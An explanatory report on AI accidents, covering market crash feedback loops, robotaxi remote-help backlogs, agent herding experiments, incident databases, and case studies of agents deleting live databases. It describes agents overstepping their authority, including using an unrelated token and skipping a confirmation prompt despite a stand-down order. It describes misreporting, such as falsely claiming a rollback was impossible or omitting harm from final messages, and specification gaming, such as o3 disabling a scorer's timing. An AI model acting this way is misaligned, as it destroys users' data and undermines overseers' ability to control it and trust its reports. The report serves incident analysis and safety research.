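The fund group was hedging shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. In an earlier sale, the group had used manual trading and programs that did consider price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time, the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

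The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Because there were too few other buyers, they began trading contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 15 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the sell program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

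A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Let *s* be the number of contracts the program sells in one minute, let *k* be the number of times other traders then pass each of them on within that minute, and let *B* be all other trading. In the next minute, the program sells

0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*) × *s*)

Each extra contract sold in one minute adds 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts to the next minute's sales. If *k* is 3, it adds 0.36 contracts and the effect dies away, but if *k* is above about 10, it adds more than 1 and sales keep growing. The value of *k* is unknown and probably changed from minute to minute.

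The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and roughly 7,000 a minute afterwards, when the price was rising. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned, so to explain the crash we also have to explain why they had been missing.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected to the emphasis on one customer. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, the company called the sale legitimate hedging and noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. The volume comparison is a weak defence, because the program sold the contracts in 20 minutes and much of the day's volume consisted of traders passing the same contracts around. CME also argued, more convincingly, that prices were under pressure well before the sale began.

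According to the regulators' figures, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who were mainly selling sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and investors who were mainly buying bought about 50,000 more than they sold. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, the remaining 45,000 would have roughly matched the purchases. This rough calculation may exaggerate the program's importance, because some of the buyers probably came only because the price had fallen.

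In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility on the day of the crash. To test part of this explanation, Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active high-frequency accounts and measured, second by second, how the accounts' combined holdings changed with recent prices on the three previous days. They then tested whether this relationship changed during the crash. They found almost no significant change as prices fell, but the pattern did change for a group of slower traders who also buy and sell throughout the day.

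This is the best evidence that watching each agent alone can miss an interaction effect. A monitor that compared the high-frequency traders with their own past behaviour would probably have raised no alarm. However, the study pooled the 16 accounts, so one firm's odd behaviour could have disappeared in the total. The official account also doesn't independently confirm the finding, since the regulators drew partly on an early version of the same study.

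Normal behaviour can still contribute to a crash. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, which is a stronger claim than that they traded as usual. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the imbalance of 30,000. Selling quickly to stay under that level pushes prices down when few buyers are waiting, though it is harmless when there are plenty.

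Another dispute concerns how the fund's program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it a more passive seller than the official account implies. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. In a 2010 statement titled *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Cancelled orders do not appear in a log of completed trades. If such orders contributed to the crash, part of it falls outside the definition of an unintended action.

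The crash could also count as specification gaming, but an interaction effect seems the better main type, with the incomplete goal as secondary. The fund group surely did not want to sell into a collapse, and its instructions left out price. However, the program did what its written goal required, CME considered this way of selling consistent with market practice, and there is no record of a narrower goal.

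### A shared pause and many separate ones

The exchange's five-second pause was an automatic guard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If one stop order triggers another, the price can drop a long way in an instant. When the exchange's software calculated that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about 0.6% at that day's low, it stopped all trades. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

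CME Group (2010) credits the recovery to the chance the five-second pause gave traders to revise their orders. That is plausible, although the company was praising its own safeguard. Kirilenko and colleagues listed how the pause worked as an open question in their slides. The pause can't have worked mainly by slowing the sell program, since five seconds without trading removes only a twelfth of a minute's volume. It was also too short for most people to reconsider, so the orders that arrived in time probably came from programs or from people who were already about to buy. The recovery followed the pause so closely that it seems unlikely the price would have turned at that moment anyway.

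In the stock market, by contrast, automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of those programs did. Staff then checked whether the data were wrong and how much their firms stood to lose. Some firms returned with less attractive offers, and others withdrew completely. Together, the pauses removed buyers that the rest of the market needed, even though each pause was prudent for the firm that made it.

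Orders to sell at any price then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The two markets differ in other ways, since E-minis trade on a single exchange and shares trade on many, but the pauses also worked differently. The shared pause stopped all trading while orders accumulated for an auction to match, whereas trading continued with fewer and fewer participants during the separate pauses. The SEC soon began testing shared pauses in individual stocks.

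### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

Agents in a fleet can interfere with one another by competing for human help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

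By Waymo's own account, simultaneous requests overloaded its response. The company gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stalled cars, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the requests caused. The power cut also disabled cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have stalled because they could not reach anyone. Fewer requests or more staff would reduce the backlog, but cars that lose their connection would need to be able to clear the road without help.

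A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars seldom wait long at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue. The stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, including other robotaxis.

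The long delay was an interaction effect and not just a common-cause failure. A single power cut affected every car, but the delay came from the other cars' requests, and a lone car at a dark signal would have received its answer promptly. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote help.

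Asking a person for confirmation is a standard way to prevent misidentification, and Waymo introduced it as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, and Waymo has not published how often that check prevents a mistake.

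Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. A fleet cannot copy the exchange's pause exactly, because halted cars, unlike halted orders, block lanes. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may therefore have to restart cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as a separate case.

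### Groups of language-model agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticizes developers for mostly testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly work alongside one another. It distinguishes agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents with different goals that end up in conflict, and agents that collude when people want them to compete. It also warns that if a few models underlie a vast number of agents, the agents may all react to the same signal in the same way.

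In GovSim, a 2024 test, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In related experiments, when one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

A much larger experiment shows how agents can mislead one another without exchanging messages. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, to recommend songs from the same set of 48. The songs were newly generated and existed only as titles and lyrics. Each agent in turn picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

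The design copied Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without information about the others. Sixteen groups of 720 could see how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight of those groups also saw the most popular songs at the top of the list.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group departed from the independent one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

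*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the group and *q*ᵢ is its share among the independent agents. If two songs each get half of the recommendations from independent agents but split them 90 to 10 in the group, *D* is about 0.37. *D* is zero when the shares are the same in both.

All 13 models diverged significantly when agents could see the counts. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as people did when songs appeared in random order, and four times as much when songs appeared in order of popularity. The first 30 agents in a group had an outsized influence. For every model, their choices in the popularity-ordered groups predicted the songs' later success better than the independent agents' choices did. People's choices in Music Lab tended to move back towards the better songs over time, but the agents' choices were less likely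 to do so.

The comparison with people is loose, because Music Lab's participants could hear the songs. A bad song recommendation also harmed nobody, and the agents had little reason to resist the crowd. More capable models were less susceptible to its influence: GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while the small Gemma 3 4B exceeded it more than eightfold. Newer models may therefore do better. But the same situation arises whenever one agent can see earlier agents' verdicts, for example when several agents review the same code and each sees how many have already approved it.

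There is less evidence from agents with real tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes action loops among the failures of live language-model agents. Participants were probing those agents for weaknesses, so the results show which failures can happen under pressure but don't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

### Flash war

The "flash war" on UNIDIR's chart of possible failures is a conjecture based on the Flash Crash. Two countries' autonomous weapons would respond to each other faster than commanders could intervene, and a minor incident would grow into a war that neither government had chosen. The arithmetic is the same as for the book. If each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it received, a full exchange multiplies the force by 1.44, and ten exchanges multiply it by 38. If each side answers with 20% less, ten exchanges reduce the force to about 1% of its initial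 level.

The nearest real case is the F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot battery in 2003. The battery's automatic action provoked the attack, although the aircraft and the battery belonged to the same country and the pilot decided to fire. The incident ended after one exchange.

Hammond and colleagues also cite simulations by Rivera and others (2024), in which language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting positions and when peaceful options were available. The results are a reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but they are weak evidence for a flash war, which depends on speed and on how real weapons respond. Hammond and colleagues add that sufficiently reliable AI might avoid some of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts.

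The analogy with markets is weak in several places, and some of the differences make a flash war less likely. Missiles and drones take time to travel and they run out, whereas a trading program can place thousands of orders a minute for as long as the market is open. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits, so the analogy fits them better.

Other differences would make a flash war worse than a crash. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, but no equally dependable force limits an attack. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades after the crash. The five-second pause is the least transferable part of the analogy, because no operator can see the moves of two hostile armies and pause both. Governments would have to agree on a substitute in advance, such as a hotline or a rule that weapons may not return fire across a border without human approval.

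### What to watch and what to stop

A monitor for interaction effects has to measure a property of the whole system, and the obvious measure can be wrong. High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth every day while their holdings hardly change, so watching for this pattern would not have singled out the Flash Crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' slides, between 2:32 and 2:45 on the three previous days they bought and sold an average of about 47,500 contracts, and their holdings changed by an average of only 45. On the day of the crash they traded about 306,000 and their holdings changed by about 1,400. Their holdings changed less relative to their trading on the quiet days, so an alarm set off by a low ratio would have sounded on those days instead of the day of the crash.

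Those traders' total volume was a better signal, at more than six times its usual level. The supply of waiting buy orders was better still, because it had already fallen by more than half at 2:30, before the sell program started. By 2:45:28 it was below 1% of the morning's level. An alarm set at half the morning's level would have given about 15 minutes' warning. Whether that would be useful depends on how often the supply halves on afternoons when nothing goes wrong.

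For a robotaxi fleet, the equivalent measures are the number of cars waiting for help and how quickly that number is growing. For language-model agents, an operator could adapt Hashemi and colleagues' design by keeping a small share of the agents from seeing the others' choices and comparing the two groups. If the groups' choices diverge, the agents that can see one another's choices are probably copying them. This reduces efficiency somewhat, since the isolated agents cannot benefit from what the others have learned.

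After an alarm, stopping one agent is enough if the loop cannot continue without it. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral alone. In a market with thousands of participants, it is hard to know which one to stop, and removing a buyer can deepen a crash. Pausing all of them at once avoids that choice, and no agent has to react to the others' withdrawal. The pause also gives supervisors time to change a rule before the same loop starts again.

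Pausing interacting agents requires someone with authority over all of them. CME could pause every E-mini trader, and Waymo could pause its whole fleet. Amazon could have frozen both book listings if anyone there had been watching the price. When agents belong to different companies and meet only through email or public websites, it is much less clear who could pause them all.

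## User reports of damage by language-model agents

Most public evidence about accidents involving language-model agents comes from people whose files or data an agent has damaged. These agents use a language model to choose tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a cloud account, and to act on the results. The company that runs an agent may have a full log of its actions, but outsiders usually see only a complaint and some screenshots, sometimes with the agent's own explanation.

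### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Several groups gather these complaints into databases. The number of reports in a database depends on how many times people use an agent (*n*), how often a use ends in damage (*p*), and how often damage leads to a report that the collectors find (*q*):

reports = *n* × *p* × *q*

A database of user reports shows only the number of reports, which depends on how often people use an agent, how often it does damage, and how often victims report the damage. Suppose people use one agent a million times and it does damage once in 5,000 uses, while they use another 50,000 times and it does damage once in 500. If one victim in ten reports the damage, the first agent has 20 reports and the second has ten, although the first does damage a tenth as often per use.

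*q* also varies with the kind of damage, because people report what they notice and what makes them angry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. In the reports that showed what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. The true share is probably lower, because users who never notice a missing file don't report it.

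People who collect incident reports can correct for some of these problems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates. They could not correct for who publishes reports. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm and most of the rest were demonstrations. One research website supplied 75 of the 336, none involving real harm, and excluding them raises the share with real harm to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of their counts as a failure rate, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

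Individual reports contain mistakes too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to check 253 incident reports, each against the most detailed source available. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and sources contradicted the other two. In one of those, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

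An agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence of what happened. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents in simulation, where they could compare the agents' reports with the actual events. The final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. Even a report that admits all the harm is text the model generates after the event, and it may not describe what led to the action.

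Logs of ordinary use would supply the total number of sessions, which is needed to calculate how often agents cause damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, but grades the evidence as only "directional". Developers hold far more logs but keep most private.

### What users report about coding assistants

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the most detailed study of user complaints. It covers 16,586 posts from the public GitHub issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, where users report problems to developers. Three language models voted on which posts concerned safety, narrowing them to 789. Three people then read those posts and confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary, well-meant use.

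To compare these with academic research, Al Hasan and Biswas also searched 22 leading conferences and journals from 2020 to 2025. They screened 68,816 papers and kept 185 that described failures of AI-written code.

The first author drew up initial categories from the papers and from 118 of the posts. Two more annotators trained on 100 posts, then labelled sets of 30 and 39 on their own, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels. These kappas are very high, but the sets were small and the annotators had just practised with the first author. The annotators settled later disagreements by discussion.

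The result was 33 risk types. The table compares some of the types most common in user reports with some that researchers study more often.

| Risk type | User reports | Share of the 547 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operation: irreversible deletion without authorization | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Authorization bypass: getting around access controls | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
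| Contextual forgetting: losing track of earlier instructions or of the state of the work | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Deception: claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Leaking secrets, such as passwords | 44 | 8.0% | 13 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Using software packages that do not exist | 1 | 0.2% | 6 |

"Deception" here describes what the agent wrote and makes no claim about its intentions.

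One incident can have several labels, so the shares that Al Hasan and Biswas emphasize, for constraint violations, destructive operations, authorization bypass and deception, can overlap. They add up to 98.9%, but this does not mean that the four types cover nearly all incidents. The 547 incidents have at least 990 labels, or about 1.8 each. One report from September 2025 includes both a constraint violation and a deception. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file and then falsely claimed to have undone the change.

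The overlap also weakens the study's finding that the three most common types account for the majority of failures. Their shares add up to 83.2%, but if every destructive operation and authorization bypass was also a constraint violation, the three types together would cover only 40.4% of incidents.

Several labels describe an outcome without identifying the type of error. A destructive operation could belong to any of the six classes used here. A constraint violation usually involves overstepping authority. "Evasive repair", in which the agent hides an error or a failing test without fixing the fault, is specification gaming. Only 13 reports are labelled "evasive repair", but Al Hasan and Biswas list "reward exploitation", their term for pursuing a measurable stand-in for the real goal, as a contributing factor in 122. Specification gaming may therefore be much more common than the "evasive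 repair" count suggests.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity, and over 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. Neither figure measures how dangerous agents are in general, because people seldom report trivial faults, and bug fixing may be common in the reports simply because it is common at work. They acknowledge this limitation, although they state elsewhere that the risk of catastrophic failure increases with autonomy.

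The age of the papers and the limits of what users notice help explain the gap between users and researchers. Many of the papers date from when coding assistants only suggested code and could not delete a database. Users rarely recognize copied code, so a single copyright complaint doesn't show that the problem is rare. But other evidence also suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to accidents. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used safety test for agents, are attacks.

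### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its login details did not match. It then found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. The token allowed far more than the task required, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

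The volume held the live database and its backups. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single command had deleted everything in nine seconds.

It is less certain what the agent took the volume to be. According to a copy of the post on Readwise, when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the deletion. A record of its reasoning before the command would be better evidence.

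Nobody had a chance to stop the deletion. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog, but commands sent by programs took effect at once. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the newer data.

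The hosting company eventually restored the data from its own backups and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is machine-written and records "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database has a report that reproduces an earlier press story, which retells Crane's post. These reports rely on the same witness, so they are not independent confirmations.

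If the agent's explanation is true, this was mainly a case of misidentification. It was secondarily a case of overstepping authority, because nobody had given the agent the token for this job. If the explanation is false, the agent may only have overstepped its authority. In either case, a token that could not delete volumes would have prevented the loss.

### Three more deletions

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community, while moving the community's cloud systems. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a "state file" listing the resources it manages. Kaya and colleagues write that the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command with an out-of-date state file. The command also removed the automatic backups, but Amazon's support staff found a copy that Amazon held internally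 and restored the data a day later.

The outdated file led the agent to delete the wrong things. That makes this case a misidentification, and it does not look like a stale order. Wang and colleagues also class it as a wrong target. They rebuilt the case as a cloud-operations task, but no model they tested repeated the deletion. They think this is probably because public reports describe the command but leave out most of the conversation before it.

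In the same month, an assistant deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of a user who had told it only to suggest which ones to delete. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects language models to personal accounts. Wang and colleagues report that it lost the instruction when it "compacted" its context, replacing earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space.

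This case is close to the boundary between two types. The order to sort the inbox was still in force, so by the six questions the assistant overstepped its authority. But it no longer had the rule it was breaking, so testing whether it obeys rules it can see would not detect the problem. As with a stale order, the remedy is to keep the current instruction where the agent cannot lose it.

The most disputed of these deletions happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

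Wang and colleagues tested whether a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site could explain this incident, which looks like disobedience because of the freeze. In their reconstruction, a routine software test wiped the live records if the two shared a database. Current models ran the test and wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the test used a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

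The reconstruction is good evidence that a shared database can cause such a deletion, even during a freeze. It is weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs and filled in details the reports left out. When they ran the same reconstruction with two commercial coding products, the agents asked for permission and deleted nothing in six sessions.

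### An agent that escalated after reading an article

Investigators can establish much more when they have the logs. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) draws on system logs, command history and messages between agents from an incident at a university laboratory where six agents worked. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an oversight agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its work.

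The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new tool for developers. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", but the oversight agent objected, and the head decided against installing it. The oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread was written for human developers and contained no attack. The main agent argued that the tool would solve a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning roughly "go on", and the agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval". It began the installation in the same turn, without waiting for a reply.

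| What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Installing the tool's add-ons | A confirmation prompt stopped it |
| The same command with an option that skips the prompt | It installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the register of the 17 it already had |
| Installing a package for the whole computer | It succeeded |
| Setting up account access | The computer could not find the program |
| Installing system software as administrator | The computer refused permission |

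After about 12 minutes the head noticed, asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop, which it did. The oversight agent found the computer-wide package about 18 hours later and removed it, but missed the 107 add-ons and the damaged register, which went unnoticed until a fuller review days after the incident.

Under the six questions, this counts as overstepping authority, since the order to stand down was still in force and the agent had acknowledged it. Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for cases where ordinary content precedes an unauthorized action. They offer it as a hypothesis, and it is hard to tell how much the thread mattered. The logs contain nothing comparable from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access, which suggests that something that day made a difference. But the agent had wanted to install the tool before it saw the thread,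 and it had standing instructions both to ask first and to "be resourceful before asking". "Continué" was also ambiguous. Running the same conversation many times with and without the thread would help separate these causes.

### The records an investigator needs

Three researchers, one of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a method for investigating such cases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation. They divide causes into three groups:

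- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access, or missing or false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent notices information, understands it, decides what to do or carries out the decision. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

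An incident usually involves several of these. At PocketOS, the powerful token in an unrelated file was a contextual factor. If the agent's explanation is right, the agent also made an error of understanding when it assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.

Ezell and colleagues then list the records that could be used to test each explanation. Activity logs record what the user asked, what the agent read, any reasoning it wrote down and what it did. System documents identify which version was running and what had changed recently. Tool records cover what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and its state before and after. Written reasoning can provide evidence about all three groups of causes, but they caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

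Public databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports, so they rarely contain such records. Kumar and colleagues could not establish tool access for any of their 487 records. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact version of the system and basic facts about its tools. Developers would keep the full logs for investigators, though privacy limits how long they can do so. In 2025, Anthropic's default was 30 days, and it had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. Under a 30-day policy, the log would have been deleted about five months before the developer found out.

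### One deletion, three explanations

Suppose a developer asks an agent on Monday to delete a test database once the week's tests finish. On Thursday the agent deletes a database that customers are using. The command in the log looks the same in each of the following versions of this incident.

| Type | What happened | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | A configuration file pointed to the live database, and the agent took it for the test one | The file and the database name that the agent saw before it acted |
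| Stale order | On Wednesday the team moved customers onto the test database, and nobody cancelled the request | Dated messages and the history of changes to the database |
| Overstepping authority | The agent's login could not delete the test database, so it used an administrator's, which removed the live one too | The list of permissions and the login that the command used |

Asking the agent would not establish which explanation is right, because it could produce a fluent apology for any of the three. The records could also show that two explanations are both true, for example if the agent used an administrator's login on a database it had misidentified.

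### Safeguards against these deletions

How well a visible label guards against misidentification depends on its wording. Wang and colleagues took the simulated incidents that each model repeated most often, in which 85% to 98% of sessions ended in harm, and added a note after each tool's output. When the note stated only the fact, such as that the tests use the production database, 58% to 82% of sessions still ended in harm. When the note also gave the consequence, that the tests would erase the database, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other four models. A warning of what the next command will destroy is therefore probably more useful than a label reading "production", but someone has to know about the danger in advance to write that warning.

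To guard against lost instructions and stale orders, the software needs to store the current instruction outside the agent's working memory. It could reinsert the instruction after every summary and check it against the latest request before a deletion. That might have saved the emails, but it would not necessarily have helped in the university laboratory, where the agent had acknowledged the order to stand down. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, harm remained at 67% to 80% even when the user's message restated the rule. A mail account that lets the assistant label messages but not delete them prevents deletions even if the agent forgets or disobeys an instruction.

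Narrow credentials apply the same idea to overstepping. They cannot prevent mistakes within the permitted task, because an agent whose task requires deleting some records can delete the wrong ones. Kaya and colleagues tested small language models on database tasks with hidden hazards. Restricting permissions in line with the database makers' recommendations reduced losses on six of eight systems, but the effect was clear on only two.

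Delayed deletion works for all three types if somebody notices in time, but it would miss many other accidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the harmful operation was a write in 44% of cases and a deletion in 39%. Writes include replacing good files with bad ones. Delaying deletion doesn't protect a file that an agent overwrites, so the storage system also has to keep earlier versions.

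Agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deleted the backups they could reach, but separate backups saved the databases. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes against four common database systems, the makers' minimum backup setup restored every protected record that the scripts had destroyed. Backups cannot undo a leaked password or a sent email, so for those actions safeguards have to be in place before the agent acts.

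## Experiments on specification gaming

Specification gaming is harder to notice than a deletion, which people usually discover because something they need is missing. The agent delivers the result its owner measures, so the owner has little reason to look for a problem. Most of the evidence for specification gaming comes from experiments in which researchers could inspect the runs or had built the loophole themselves.

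Researchers often call this behaviour "reward hacking". The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Many call it cheating, although that word suggests a motive that experiments cannot always establish.

### Why more search can make the result worse

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and a set of tests scores each attempt from 0 to 10. The developer wants a program that works for customers. A genuine repair is worth its score to the developer, and is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 9. One attempt in 100 exploits a flaw in the tests, so it scores 10 but is worth nothing. The agent makes *n* attempts and submits the one with the highest score.

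The chance that no attempt exploits the flaw is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of *n* honest repairs is worth 9*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The average true value of what the agent submits is therefore

0.99ⁿ × 9*n* / (*n* + 1)

| Attempts | Chance of finding the exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

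The true value peaks at about ten attempts. Further attempts mostly raise the chance of finding the exploit, and the score keeps rising while the program gets worse. If the developer closed half the loopholes, so that one attempt in 200 was an exploit, the chance of finding one in 100 attempts would drop from 63% to 39%. With 1,000 attempts, it would still be above 99%.

These numbers are invented, and the pattern assumes the agent submits whatever scores highest. If the tests had no flaw, or if the agent rejected the exploits it found, more search would only help.

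The search can also happen during training, without the model planning it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a scoring model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention the creatures, their output was used to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning them persistently.

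### From game scores to language models

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of cases of specification gaming, mostly from agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one well-known case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 case in which a program evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft. The program applied a force so large that the simulator's number for it overflowed and became zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing.

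The score was the only information these early agents had about what their designers wanted. The boat's program, for example, had no general knowledge of races. Language models can describe what a user wants in some detail, so it is more surprising that they game their tasks too.

### How often models game their tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on software and AI research tasks. An early version of o3 gamed its tasks in 0.7% of runs on one set and about 30% on another, RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, making it easier to bypass, or because the tasks were harder.

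In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The model submitted code that found the correct answer where the scorer had already stored it. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

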